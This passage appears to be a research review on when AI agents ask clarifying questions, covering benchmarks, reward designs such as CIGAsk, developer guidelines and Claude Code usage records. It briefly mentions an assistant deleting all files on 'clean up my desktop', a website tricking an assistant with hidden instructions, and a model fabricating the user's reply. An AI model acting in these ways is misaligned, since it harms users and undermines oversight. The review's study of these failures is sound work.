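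Opus 5.5 looks much less inclined to ask in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated people who describe their needs in different ways. In tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 percent of cases and Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. None of the other models asked in more than 5 percent. The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent may recognise a gap that makes a task impossible but miss one that only makes the result less useful.

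Agents also often asked about the wrong things. Of 609 questions from all the models in that test, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said. In the information tasks, when agents asked about a missing requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, designed a stricter test of whether agents ask about what matters. Their 43 planning tasks include pairs of similar facts, only one of which affects the best plan. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles, and the best plan depends on vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline but not on vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline. An agent that asks about everything will discover both deadlines, while one that thinks about its plan should ask mainly about vehicle 1.

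Four frontier models discovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the matching facts that didn't matter. Their first plans were unworkable in 58 to 98 percent of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts. The models could usually make a workable plan with all the facts, but they were not much better than chance at choosing which facts to ask for.

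### Simulated users and real people

Almost all of these results depend on a simulated user who already knows the answer and gives it at once. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real person. To measure the difference, Tang and colleagues had 19 people answer questions from an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 79 sessions, and ran the same 22 tasks with an ordinary simulated user.

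| | Real people | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| First plan unworkable | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the fact needed to correct it | 43% | 7% |
| Final plan unworkable | 7.6% | 6.1% |

People often said that a plan was wrong without saying why, whereas the simulated user nearly always supplied the missing fact. A test that relies on a simulated user will therefore tend to make recovering from a mistake look easier than it is.

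There was no real difference in the final plans, however, as the two rates correspond to about 6 failures in 79 sessions and 4 in 66. Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which seems to have been enough to make up for unhelpful replies. The first plans were better with real people. Both kinds of user were supposed to answer only questions about particular objects, such as one vehicle, but people may have applied the rule less strictly than the software did. Simulated users can therefore make one stage too easy and another too hard.

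Simulated users can also supply wrong information. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 percent contradicted it. Agents that got a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest. *ClarEval* (2026) avoids invented details by using fixed rules to choose from scripted answers, which are more consistent but even less like a real person's. In a check of 200 decisions about whether a question had asked for the missing detail, the rules matched a language model's judgment 193 times.

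A simulated user's personality also affects the results. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compares a neutral user with a fussy expert in long coding sessions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3 percent of the tasks with the neutral user. With the expert, they solved 25.3 and 22.7 percent, respectively, and their conversations were almost twice as long.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by not answering the agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked one, they replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average result when it had full instructions. This is generous, because it assumes that an agent gets all the missing information by asking any question, however poor. Even so, they estimate that asking would help agents finish incomplete work but would not prevent most violations of unstated constraints. An agent that doesn't suspect a constraint exists has no reason to ask about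 it. They used GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 models, and how often an agent asked depended more on the surrounding software than on the model.

### Removed details and natural gaps

The gaps researchers create by deleting details may differ from those users leave by forgetting to mention them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with real ones that human reviewers had judged incomplete, and found that the real ones contained more error messages, code, links and half-finished thoughts. A real user's report may therefore look detailed but lack an essential fact, which is probably harder to notice than a missing page of text.

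Results may also depend on how researchers remove information. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could be especially difficult for agents, because they confidently guessed which file was meant. Deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to notice. Pu and colleagues used deletion in their final set of tasks, so those tasks may overstate how well agents would notice gaps when a manager writes "the customer list" without saying which one.

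*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* compared the first questions that three junior researchers asked a research agent over two weeks with the final versions of those questions. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version added information, most often about the question's scope. The study then removed the same kinds of information from other questions to create artificial first attempts. When GPT-4o had to tell these from the researchers' own first attempts, it was right 58 percent of the time in one round and 54 percent in another, where guessing would give 50 percent. This suggests that the artificial questions resembled real ones, although three people can't represent everyone who uses such agents, and GPT-4o may have missed differences that another reader would see.

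It is also hard to say how often a sensible person would ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people judged that at least 96 percent of a sample of vague requests called for a question. Qwen3.5-27B, with no prompt to ask, asked about 2 percent of the time. But the two people saw the complete request beside the vague one, so they knew exactly what was missing and couldn't judge the vague request as a newcomer would. That can't explain all of such a large gap, but 96 percent is too high a standard for a listener who sees only the vague request.

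### What a question costs

An agent that asked about everything would do well in many of these tests, because the simulated user never gets tired or annoyed. Some tests penalise unnecessary questions or limit the number of questions, but this doesn't reproduce the burden of taking up a real person's time.

Pu and colleagues tried to make questions seem burdensome by describing the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 300 attempts at the online-tool tasks, Sonnet asked 186 questions when the prompt didn't describe the user, and the gain in partial progress was 23.3 points. When the prompt described someone waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, but the gain was only slightly larger, at 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124, and the gain fell to 16.7 points. Sonnet also asked less about details it could do without, so it seems to have had some sense of which questions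 mattered. But the executive existed only in the prompt, so the questions didn't interrupt anyone's work.

How much work a question holds up also depends on what else the person and the agent have to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that looks for the answer itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent with other work can do it while waiting for a reply. A manager with one agent may be happy to answer ten questions a day. With twenty such agents, the manager would get two hundred and would probably start answering without reading them properly.

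The harm from not asking is easier to build into a test, and agents don't seem to give it enough weight. When Ji and colleagues tested the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, cues about how far a mistake could spread only weakly affected what the agents did.

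## Training agents to ask, and the rules developers give them

Some agents, such as Qwen 3 Coder, can write questions but ask them only when required to. Researchers have begun to train agents to ask on their own, and the companies that build agents write down when they want an agent to stop and check.

### Why ordinary training may favour guessing

Late in training, developers have a language model write many responses, then adjust it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people, from another model, or from a program that compares the response with a known answer. If the score is based on a single response, one that asks a question tends to score lower than one that gives an answer.

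Suppose that eight in ten managers who write "clean up the customer list" want duplicates merged, and the other two want inactive customers removed. If doing the right job scores 1, an agent that always merges duplicates averages 0.8. An agent that asks which job the manager wants scores 0 because it hasn't cleaned anything, so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right does better on average. If the scorer waited for the manager's reply and the agent then did the right job 95 percent of the time, asking would average 0.95, which is higher than guessing.

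One remedy is to score a response by what follows it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Zhang, Knox and Choi that compares responses by simulating the next turns of the conversation.

Li and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that scoring answers isn't enough to teach a model to ask. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. When they rewarded only the quality of the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7 percent of the ambiguous questions. When they added two rewards for asking well, it did so on 87.3 percent.

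This isn't a clean test of the explanation above, though. The model trained on answers alone could still ask questions, and the scorer waited for its final answer, so a good question could increase its reward indirectly. A likelier cause is that the model hardly ever tried asking. The researchers had earlier trained it on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, yet afterward it never asked any in the test. Reward can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so it can't teach a model that never asks to start asking.

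Ordinary training does not remove questions altogether. When a prompt offered the choice, the original Qwen model asked for clarification on about 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones, so it did ask, but it did not reliably distinguish the questions that needed clarification. Some commercial models, such as GPT-5.2, already ask a great deal. Agents have an incentive to guess wherever a scorer judges single answers, but it is unknown how much this explains why they don't ask.

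### CIGAsk, a reward for asking and a reward for the reply

Li and colleagues call their method CIGAsk. At each turn, the model can think, ask one question or give its answer, and it can ask up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant. The total reward for one attempt with one question is

$$R = F + B + 0.3\,G.$$

F scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by how much its words and numbers overlap with the right answer. B scores the decision to ask, based on whether the query was labeled ambiguous. If it was, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the query was labeled clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering straight away.

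G measures how much the user's reply helped. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't learn, and compute how likely it is to produce the right answer with the reply and with the reply removed:

$$G = \ln P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{reply}) - \ln P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{no reply}).$$

Limiting G to between −0.5 and 2 keeps any one exchange from dominating. The copy is frozen so that the measure doesn't change as the model learns. When the model being trained scored itself instead, it ended up asking about only 23 percent of the ambiguous queries.

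One of their examples is the question "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the right answer is 73,260. Suppose the frozen copy gives that answer a probability of 0.3 without a reply and 0.9 with the reply "as of December 31, 2019". Then G is ln 3, or about 1.10, and adds 0.33 to the reward. If the model asks only for "more context" and the user repeats the question, G is about 0.

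| What the model does | Answer score (F) | Decision to ask (B) | Value of the reply (0.3 × G) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1 | +0.3 | +0.33 | 1.63 |
| Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.30 |

If the answer score were the only reward, the lucky guess in the third row would score as high as the good question in the first. Adding the other two rewards gives them different totals and puts a vague question above a wrong guess but below a lucky one.

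The totals show only which behaviour the method favours. In training, the model makes five attempts at each query, and the method strengthens those that score above the average of the five. It makes a separate comparison for the value of the reply, only among the attempts that ask a question. A helpful question can therefore lose credit on that measure if another attempt asked a better one.

Li and colleagues tested the result on 1,952 questions about financial tables, and retrained the model with parts of the reward missing:

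| Rewards used in training | Answer score | Asked when the query was ambiguous | Asked when the query was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Answer and value of the reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and decision to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for the decision accounts for most of the increase in asking. Without it, the questions also failed about twice as often. Sometimes the model wrote a question and then invented the user's answer.

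The answer scores are less trustworthy because each comes from a single training run. When the researchers reduced the reward for the decision from 0.3 to 0.1, the answer score fell to 0.702, below the 0.736 they got with no such reward. Nothing in the method explains why a small reward should be worse than none. Chance differences that large between runs could account for much of the gap between 0.795 and the middle rows of the table, but not for the jump from 17 to 87 percent in how often the model asked.

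Only about 16 percent of the queries in this collection are ambiguous, so with a 26 percent rate of asking about clear queries, roughly three-fifths of the model's questions would go to users who had already been clear. The same method did much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of ambiguous queries and 3.1 percent of clear ones. About one in six of its questions would be unnecessary.

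The model's behaviour also depended on the user it practised with. When a weaker model played the user, its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases researchers checked, and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46 percent of ambiguous queries. Asking less often is sensible when the user's answers are usually wrong. But this dependence also means that a model trained with a perfectly reliable user may learn to trust replies more than it should.

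### Rewarding what a reply reveals about the goal

CIGAsk needs someone to label queries as ambiguous or clear in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that doesn't need those labels. Its agents handle simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and change orders or bookings by calling software tools. A failed call is often the first sign that the user left something out, so a second, much smaller model monitors each call and its result, and either asks the user a question or stays silent.

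The second model's reward is how much the exchange changes the probability it assigns to a written statement of the user's true goal. The calculation averages the log probability over the statement's tokens, so long goals don't count for more than short ones. If the average rises from −1.5 to −1.2, the reward is 0.3. Silence earns 0. A pointless question can earn less than 0, because the distracting text it adds can make the goal harder to predict. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, so that the model couldn't earn rewards by saying "tell me more".

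Deng and colleagues trained this model on shop conversations and tested it with five agents. They report that average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task. But their figures for the five agents average 27.0 percent, so the gain is about 3.4 points. It was 5.4 points on the airline tasks and 1.4 on the shop tasks. The average counts the two sets equally, although there were 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. Weighting every task equally reduces the gain to about 2.6 points. All five agents improved, which makes it less likely that the gain is luck.

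For one of these agents, Qwen3-8B, the researchers also measured success when the user's full intention was written out from the start. The agent succeeded on 18 percent of tasks, compared with 15.4 percent with the incomplete instruction and 17.8 percent with the trained questioner. The questions seem to have provided nearly all the benefit of knowing the full intention. The agent still failed more than four tasks in five because it lacked capability, which no question to the user could have supplied.

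Another version of the training rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good. With that version, the same agent succeeded on 13.2 percent of tasks, worse than when it asked no questions. The airline half of that result comes from 50 tasks, so a few failures change it a lot. The result still fits Deng and colleagues' argument that the usual training signals reward a question for being well phrased rather than for what the agent learns from the answer.

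As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions allowed, average success rose from about 15 to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that long exchanges make useful details harder for the agent to find in its record of the conversation.

### Which gaps are worth a question

Neither reward depends on whether a real user could answer. *Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), examines this and which missing information does the most damage. The researchers took 112 software reports that experts had judged badly incomplete and sorted what was missing into six categories, such as error messages, the behaviour the user expected, and steps for reproducing the fault. They then removed one to three categories at a time from other reports and gave an agent 700 of these reduced versions. The agent solved 43.8 percent of the problems with full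 reports and 23.7 percent with reduced ones.

They measured each category's effect on success using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among members of a team. Roughly, a category's value is the average change in the predicted chance of success when that category is added to each possible combination of the others. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to carry out the fix (0.098). Expected behaviour was lower, at 0.057.

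The margins of error overlap, and the researchers treat the order only as a trend. The values also average the size of each effect and ignore its direction, so they show that a category mattered to the prediction but not that having it always helped. The text and the table disagree about how often each kind of information is missing. According to the text, reports most often lack the expected behaviour (65 percent) and less often the error information (33 percent), and the researchers conclude that the most common gaps aren't the most harmful. The table reverses these percentages. If the table is right, the most common gap is also the most harmful, and a model that asked about whatever users usually forget would be doing well.

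The findings about answerable questions are easier to apply. GPT-5 labelled a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the reduced one didn't. The answers tended to be things a user could copy, look up or get by running a command, such as an error trace, the Python version or the output of a named command. A person reporting a fault is unlikely to know the answer to "What is the middleware execution order?", which is about the inside of the software. The full report is only a stand-in for the user's knowledge, since people can often find out things they didn't write down. For the customer list, "Can you send me one of the bounced emails?" is a better question than "How does the mailing system handle failed deliveries?"

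Vijayvargiya and colleagues used both findings to design rewards for an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions before the agent starts work. A set of questions scores well if the questions are specific to the report, aren't already answered in it, can be answered by the user, and concern the categories of missing information that do more harm. The researchers didn't reward success at the task itself because every training step would have required running a software agent for up to 30 turns.

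| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model and GPT-5 did about equally well, differing by three tasks out of 250. The trained model recovered 75 percent of the performance lost to missing information, and GPT-5 recovered 69 percent. The trained model's main advantage was that it asked 41 percent fewer questions.

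Removing the reward for answerable questions cut success to 24.4 percent, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm. The evidence for this is thin, because the agent still did slightly better than with no questions, and the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable just as rarely, yet the agent succeeded 29.6 percent of the time with them. Even the fully trained model asked more questions that couldn't be answered from the full report than questions that could.

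### Asking for the agent's own doubts

Many companies use models they can't retrain, so Matsnev (2026) proposes a change to the prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. A single low confidence score doesn't show whether the task is hard or the request is vague, and only a vague request is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev therefore has the agent rate two things at every step, how sure it is of its next action and how incomplete the request is. The incompleteness rating runs from 0 (nothing left open) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent must ask when it is 0.5 or higher.

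This is close to the distinction between a listener who can't do the work and one who hasn't been told enough. Matsnev tested it with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as a colour or an object. The measure was F1, which combines the share of vague requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about vague requests. A perfect F1 is 1. Using two numbers gave an F1 about 0.28 higher than using a single confidence score, and 0.21 higher than a version in which the agent could also see its earlier scores.

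The agents still weren't good at judging when to ask. Since half the requests were vague, an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of 0.67. With the new prompt, the agents averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only a tenth of the vague shopping requests. Asking every time would annoy users, which F1 doesn't measure, but the comparison shows that these agents were far from reliably recognising when a request lacked information.

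Average task success across all the tests fell slightly, from 28.6 percent with the single score to 27.0 percent with two. Matsnev attributes this to agents reasoning about whether the request was complete and giving little thought to what to do next. With about 2,500 runs of each method, the 1.6-point difference could also be due to chance.

### Users who haven't decided what they want

These methods all assume that the user already has an answer. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that users often don't. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep, and wakes to a flood. In their view, people usually start a task with a vague aim and work out what they want by sketching, comparing and changing their minds. An assistant that produces a polished result from the first vague request makes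 those decisions for them. The user may accept something they wouldn't have chosen, or keep working from the assistant's first draft because it is there.

The objection applies to clarifying questions as well as to guesses. Most training methods assume that the user knows exactly what they want but hasn't said it, so a question succeeds when it recovers the missing detail. The rewards described above include that assumption, since CIGAsk needs a right answer before the conversation starts and Deng and colleagues' method needs a written goal.

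Suppose the stored goal for the customer list is to delete inactive customers, but the manager hasn't really thought about it. The agent asks, "Might you want to win any of them back?" The manager realises that the sales team would want to, and decides to keep them. The question may be very useful, but if it lowers the probability of the stored goal from 0.5 to 0.1, G is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. CIGAsk would clip G at −0.5 and deduct 0.15 from the agent's reward because the question changed the manager's mind. If simulated users have fixed intentions, the agent also gets no practice with people who change their minds.

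Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant first infer what kind of task the user has and how far the user has got, and then choose how to help. It might give a few options to compare to someone with a rough idea, or a draft to someone with a finished outline. The assistant would weigh the expected harm of acting on a wrong inference against the burden of finding out more. This resembles the ordinary rule for when to ask, except that harm here includes steering the user towards a choice they hadn't made, which the researchers admit is hard to measure.

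Their evidence is also limited. They cite studies showing that people often write vague prompts and explore as they go, but their own test of two existing training methods consists of selected examples. In these, one method produced complete drafts too early and the other asked generic questions. Nobody has shown how often these failures occur or whether the proposed alternative would leave users better off. They accept that some people want a quick result and would find the extra steps paternalistic.

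The objection matters more for some tasks than for others. Whoever asked about the loss carryforward in 2019 wanted one particular number, and a person reporting a software fault usually knows what went wrong on their screen, so a fixed answer is a reasonable basis for a reward. It is a poor basis for an essay or a business plan, and the customer list falls in between. Jo and colleagues are most worried about agents that send emails or buy things, because a user who discovers what they wanted after seeing the result may be unable to undo the action.

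### What developers tell their agents

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI gives an example much like the manager's, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as pursuing the wrong goal, along with cases where a website tricks the assistant with hidden instructions. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

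Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on the time an agent loses by waiting. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question and keep working while it waits, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

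Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code of conduct about keeping people in control, meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company has asked for feedback on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Two of its main rules are that a model must accept being shut down and that it must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

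The three approaches would affect an irreversible step differently. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that the manager wants inactive customers deleted, and there is no backup. The passage in OpenAI's Model Spec focuses on the remaining doubt, since deletion depends on an assumption, but "as appropriate" leaves open whether 5 percent is enough to justify a question. Anthropic's constitution focuses on the deletion itself, so Claude should probably confirm first, or archive the records and keep going. Microsoft's rule about failing a task would stop the agent if the company had forbidden it to delete records. Without such a ban, the agent has nothing to work around, so Microsoft's rule alone gives it no reason to stop.

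None of these passages specifies how much doubt or possible damage should trigger a question. But a developer who trains a model with rewards like CIGAsk's has to choose how much to reward the decision to ask. When Li and colleagues raised that reward from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of ambiguous queries their model asked about rose from 68 to 87 percent, and the share of clear ones rose from 18 to 26 percent.

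## Records of people working with deployed agents

Records of ordinary work contain the gaps that users themselves leave in their instructions, whereas tests of clarifying questions use simulated users who always answer and gaps that researchers created. Most of these records concern programming, because software engineers were the first to use agents widely.

### Who stops whom

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how often this happens in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude labeled 500,000 sessions by how complex the user's goal was. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. User interruptions also rose with complexity, but more slowly.

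Anthropic also reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but gives no ratio for this. Its "more than twice" figure compares hard tasks with easy ones.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also involve more steps, so an agent that stopped to ask at random, once every hundred steps, would ask more questions on them even if it had no sense of what it didn't know.

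Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
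| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of the stops were to clarify vague requests, but instructions probably left something open more often than that. If an agent asks the manager whether to match duplicates by email address or by name, Claude might classify that as a choice of approaches. The instruction was still underspecified if the manager cares which method the agent uses. An agent that asks for a password, however, may know exactly what the user wants but be unable to do it.

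The largest group of interruptions includes both cases where users had left something out and cases where they were correcting the agent's mistakes, so it doesn't show how many a better instruction would have prevented.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of conversations with coding agents, from developers with public projects who chose to install a tool that saves them. Released in April, it had more than tripled by September, to almost 18,000 sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3 percent of turns. Users interrupted it more often, in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code it had written.

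The two studies may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues give as an example of a question a use of Claude Code's tool for presenting options to the user. Their collection contains 8,601 uses of that tool and about 229,000 prompts across all agents, or just under 4 uses per 100 prompts, which is close to the rate they report. If they counted only those uses, they missed any question that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had Claude interpret each pause, so its count could have included those questions. The users also differed, so the records don't show whether agents generally ask more often than people interrupt.

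The agents in *SWE-chat* asked questions in 6.8 percent of turns when users wanted code written, connected or reorganised, but in 2.7 percent when users wanted something explained or tested. The difference makes sense if wrong guesses do more harm in changes than in explanations.

### What changes with experience

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, unless they changed the setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions.

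These trends fit together if people move from checking every step to watching for trouble. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. After a few months, the manager might let an agent merge records unsupervised but stop it when it starts on the invoices. On this account, experience gives users a more detailed partner model, which includes both how far to trust the agent and when to step in.

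The figures cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred less supervision from the start. Because the figures don't follow one fixed group from the first session to the 750th, the average could rise as other users dropped out, even if no individual changed. Heavy users may also have attempted harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

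Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Some users may turn off the requests because they are tired of being asked, and in the data they look the same as users who turn them off because they trust the agent.

The product has also changed since February. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would soon review actions by default on most paid plans, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. A user who approves nothing by hand may then just not have changed the settings.

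Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop is compatible with the finding that experienced users interrupt more, because that finding compares interruptions per turn among users with different amounts of experience. The staff figures track interventions per session over a period when both the product and its users changed.

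Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found some evidence that skilled users object more. They had language models label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for how skilfully the person used AI and whether anything went wrong. After setting aside two large groups of unusual transcripts, they found signs of failure in 64 percent of the most skilled users' conversations and 24 percent of the least skilled users'. The most skilled users visibly reacted to the problem in 59 percent of their failures, compared with 12 percent for the least skilled.

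Part of that result follows from how users were labelled. The labelling model counted refining the AI's answers as a sign of skill and accepting them passively as a sign of its absence. People who push back therefore tend to be labelled skilled, and their failures tend to be visible. The skilled users also attempted harder tasks, and the conversations were with chat models from 2023 to 2025, not agents. Still, a rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users are getting worse results.

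### What people decide and what they leave to the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the user or by Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

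People mostly told the agent what they wanted and left it to work out how. This resembles choosing to give a description rather than an instruction when a listener will work alone for some time. The more of the planning people left to Claude, the more it tended to do before they spoke again. When Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, each prompt led to about 16 actions, compared with about 8 when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

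The remaining 30 percent of planning decisions may include some that users did not know they had left open. If a manager asks for a clean list and the agent decides to remove customers inactive for two years, the model would count that decision as Claude's. The manager may have been happy to delegate it, or may not learn until Monday that it had been made.

Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script must enforce when reconciling accounts. A typical prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

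Much of this gap seems to come from differences in what the sessions involved. When the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 percent, compared with the unadjusted increase of 140 percent, from 5 actions to 12. Expertise is still linked to longer runs of work after the adjustment, but the link is much weaker than in the unadjusted figures.

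A session counted as a "verified success" if a model judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Sessions rated novice met this standard 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those rated intermediate or higher. On a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 77 percent for novice sessions and 91 to 92 percent for the others. Most of the gain therefore came from working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more.

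The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely users worded their directions. Precise directions may themselves help a session succeed, so the comparison can't separate knowledge of the subject from skill at giving instructions. The ratings also depended on what users asked Claude to verify. A user who tells Claude to run the tests looks more expert and is also more likely to have a passing test in the record, which helps the session count as verified.

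Claude read the whole transcript before rating the user's expertise, and it also considered whether users tended to correct it or the other way round. A user may therefore look less expert because the session went badly. The researchers compared sessions of similar kinds and values, but that doesn't remove any of these overlaps between the rating and the outcome. A stronger test would have someone rate the first instruction without seeing what followed.

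Knowing how to program made only a small difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic suggests that their experience of directing people may carry over to agents, and that they may also be more likely to say when they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

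### Instructions that grow during the work

Developers often add to an instruction after seeing what the agent does with it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 74,998 messages from 899 developers using the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. GPT-5 mini labelled the messages. Only 6 percent asked for something new to be built, while 25 percent adjusted existing work and 7 percent redirected an assistant whose work ran but wasn't what the developer had meant. (A message could have several labels.)

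The researchers conclude that developers specify what they want gradually rather than all at the start. The counts alone don't prove this, because even a complete first request can lead to many small adjustments. Half the sessions had no more than three messages, so many developers did little refining. But replies such as "Nope, still gray" support the conclusion, because they make sense only in light of what came before. Developers, like the directors describing tangrams, can start with an inadequate phrase when they can correct it quickly.

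About 6 percent of developers' messages set rules for the assistant's behaviour, such as "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me", or left a choice to it with "you decide". This can help prevent misunderstandings about what a developer leaves unsaid. An assistant told "you decide", for example, doesn't have to infer whether the developer has a preference.

Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by the user's behaviour. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions, leave many decisions to the agent and don't correct it in detail. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal but make precise corrections, and "mind changers" change the goal itself. Nitpickers were the most common type. In sessions where the agent wrote over 99 percent of the saved code, they made up 36.7 percent and mind changers 4.6 percent. The rest were vague requesters or fitted no type. Neither of these groups was larger than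 the nitpickers, so vague requesters must have made up between 22 and 37 percent of those sessions.

The word "vague" may be unfair to some of these people. The researchers told GPT-5.4, which assigned the types, to use this label for people who mostly gave short commands, confirmed things or picked from options. But "the second one" is a clear reply to an agent that has just offered two choices, and a short command can be enough for an agent that has already read the project. In 69 of 100 sessions, GPT-5.4 assigned the same label that two people had settled on, so the types are only a rough guide.

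A plan seems to be a useful place to catch a misunderstanding. Claude Code can write a plan before changing anything, and the step that ends planning made up 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption but only 0.1 percent of all actions. Users who saw the plan often redirected the agent before it touched the code. For example, a manager who reads "delete everyone inactive since 2022" in a plan can still save those records. Some of these interruptions may just be users declining a plan when the product asked for approval, but the effect is similar.

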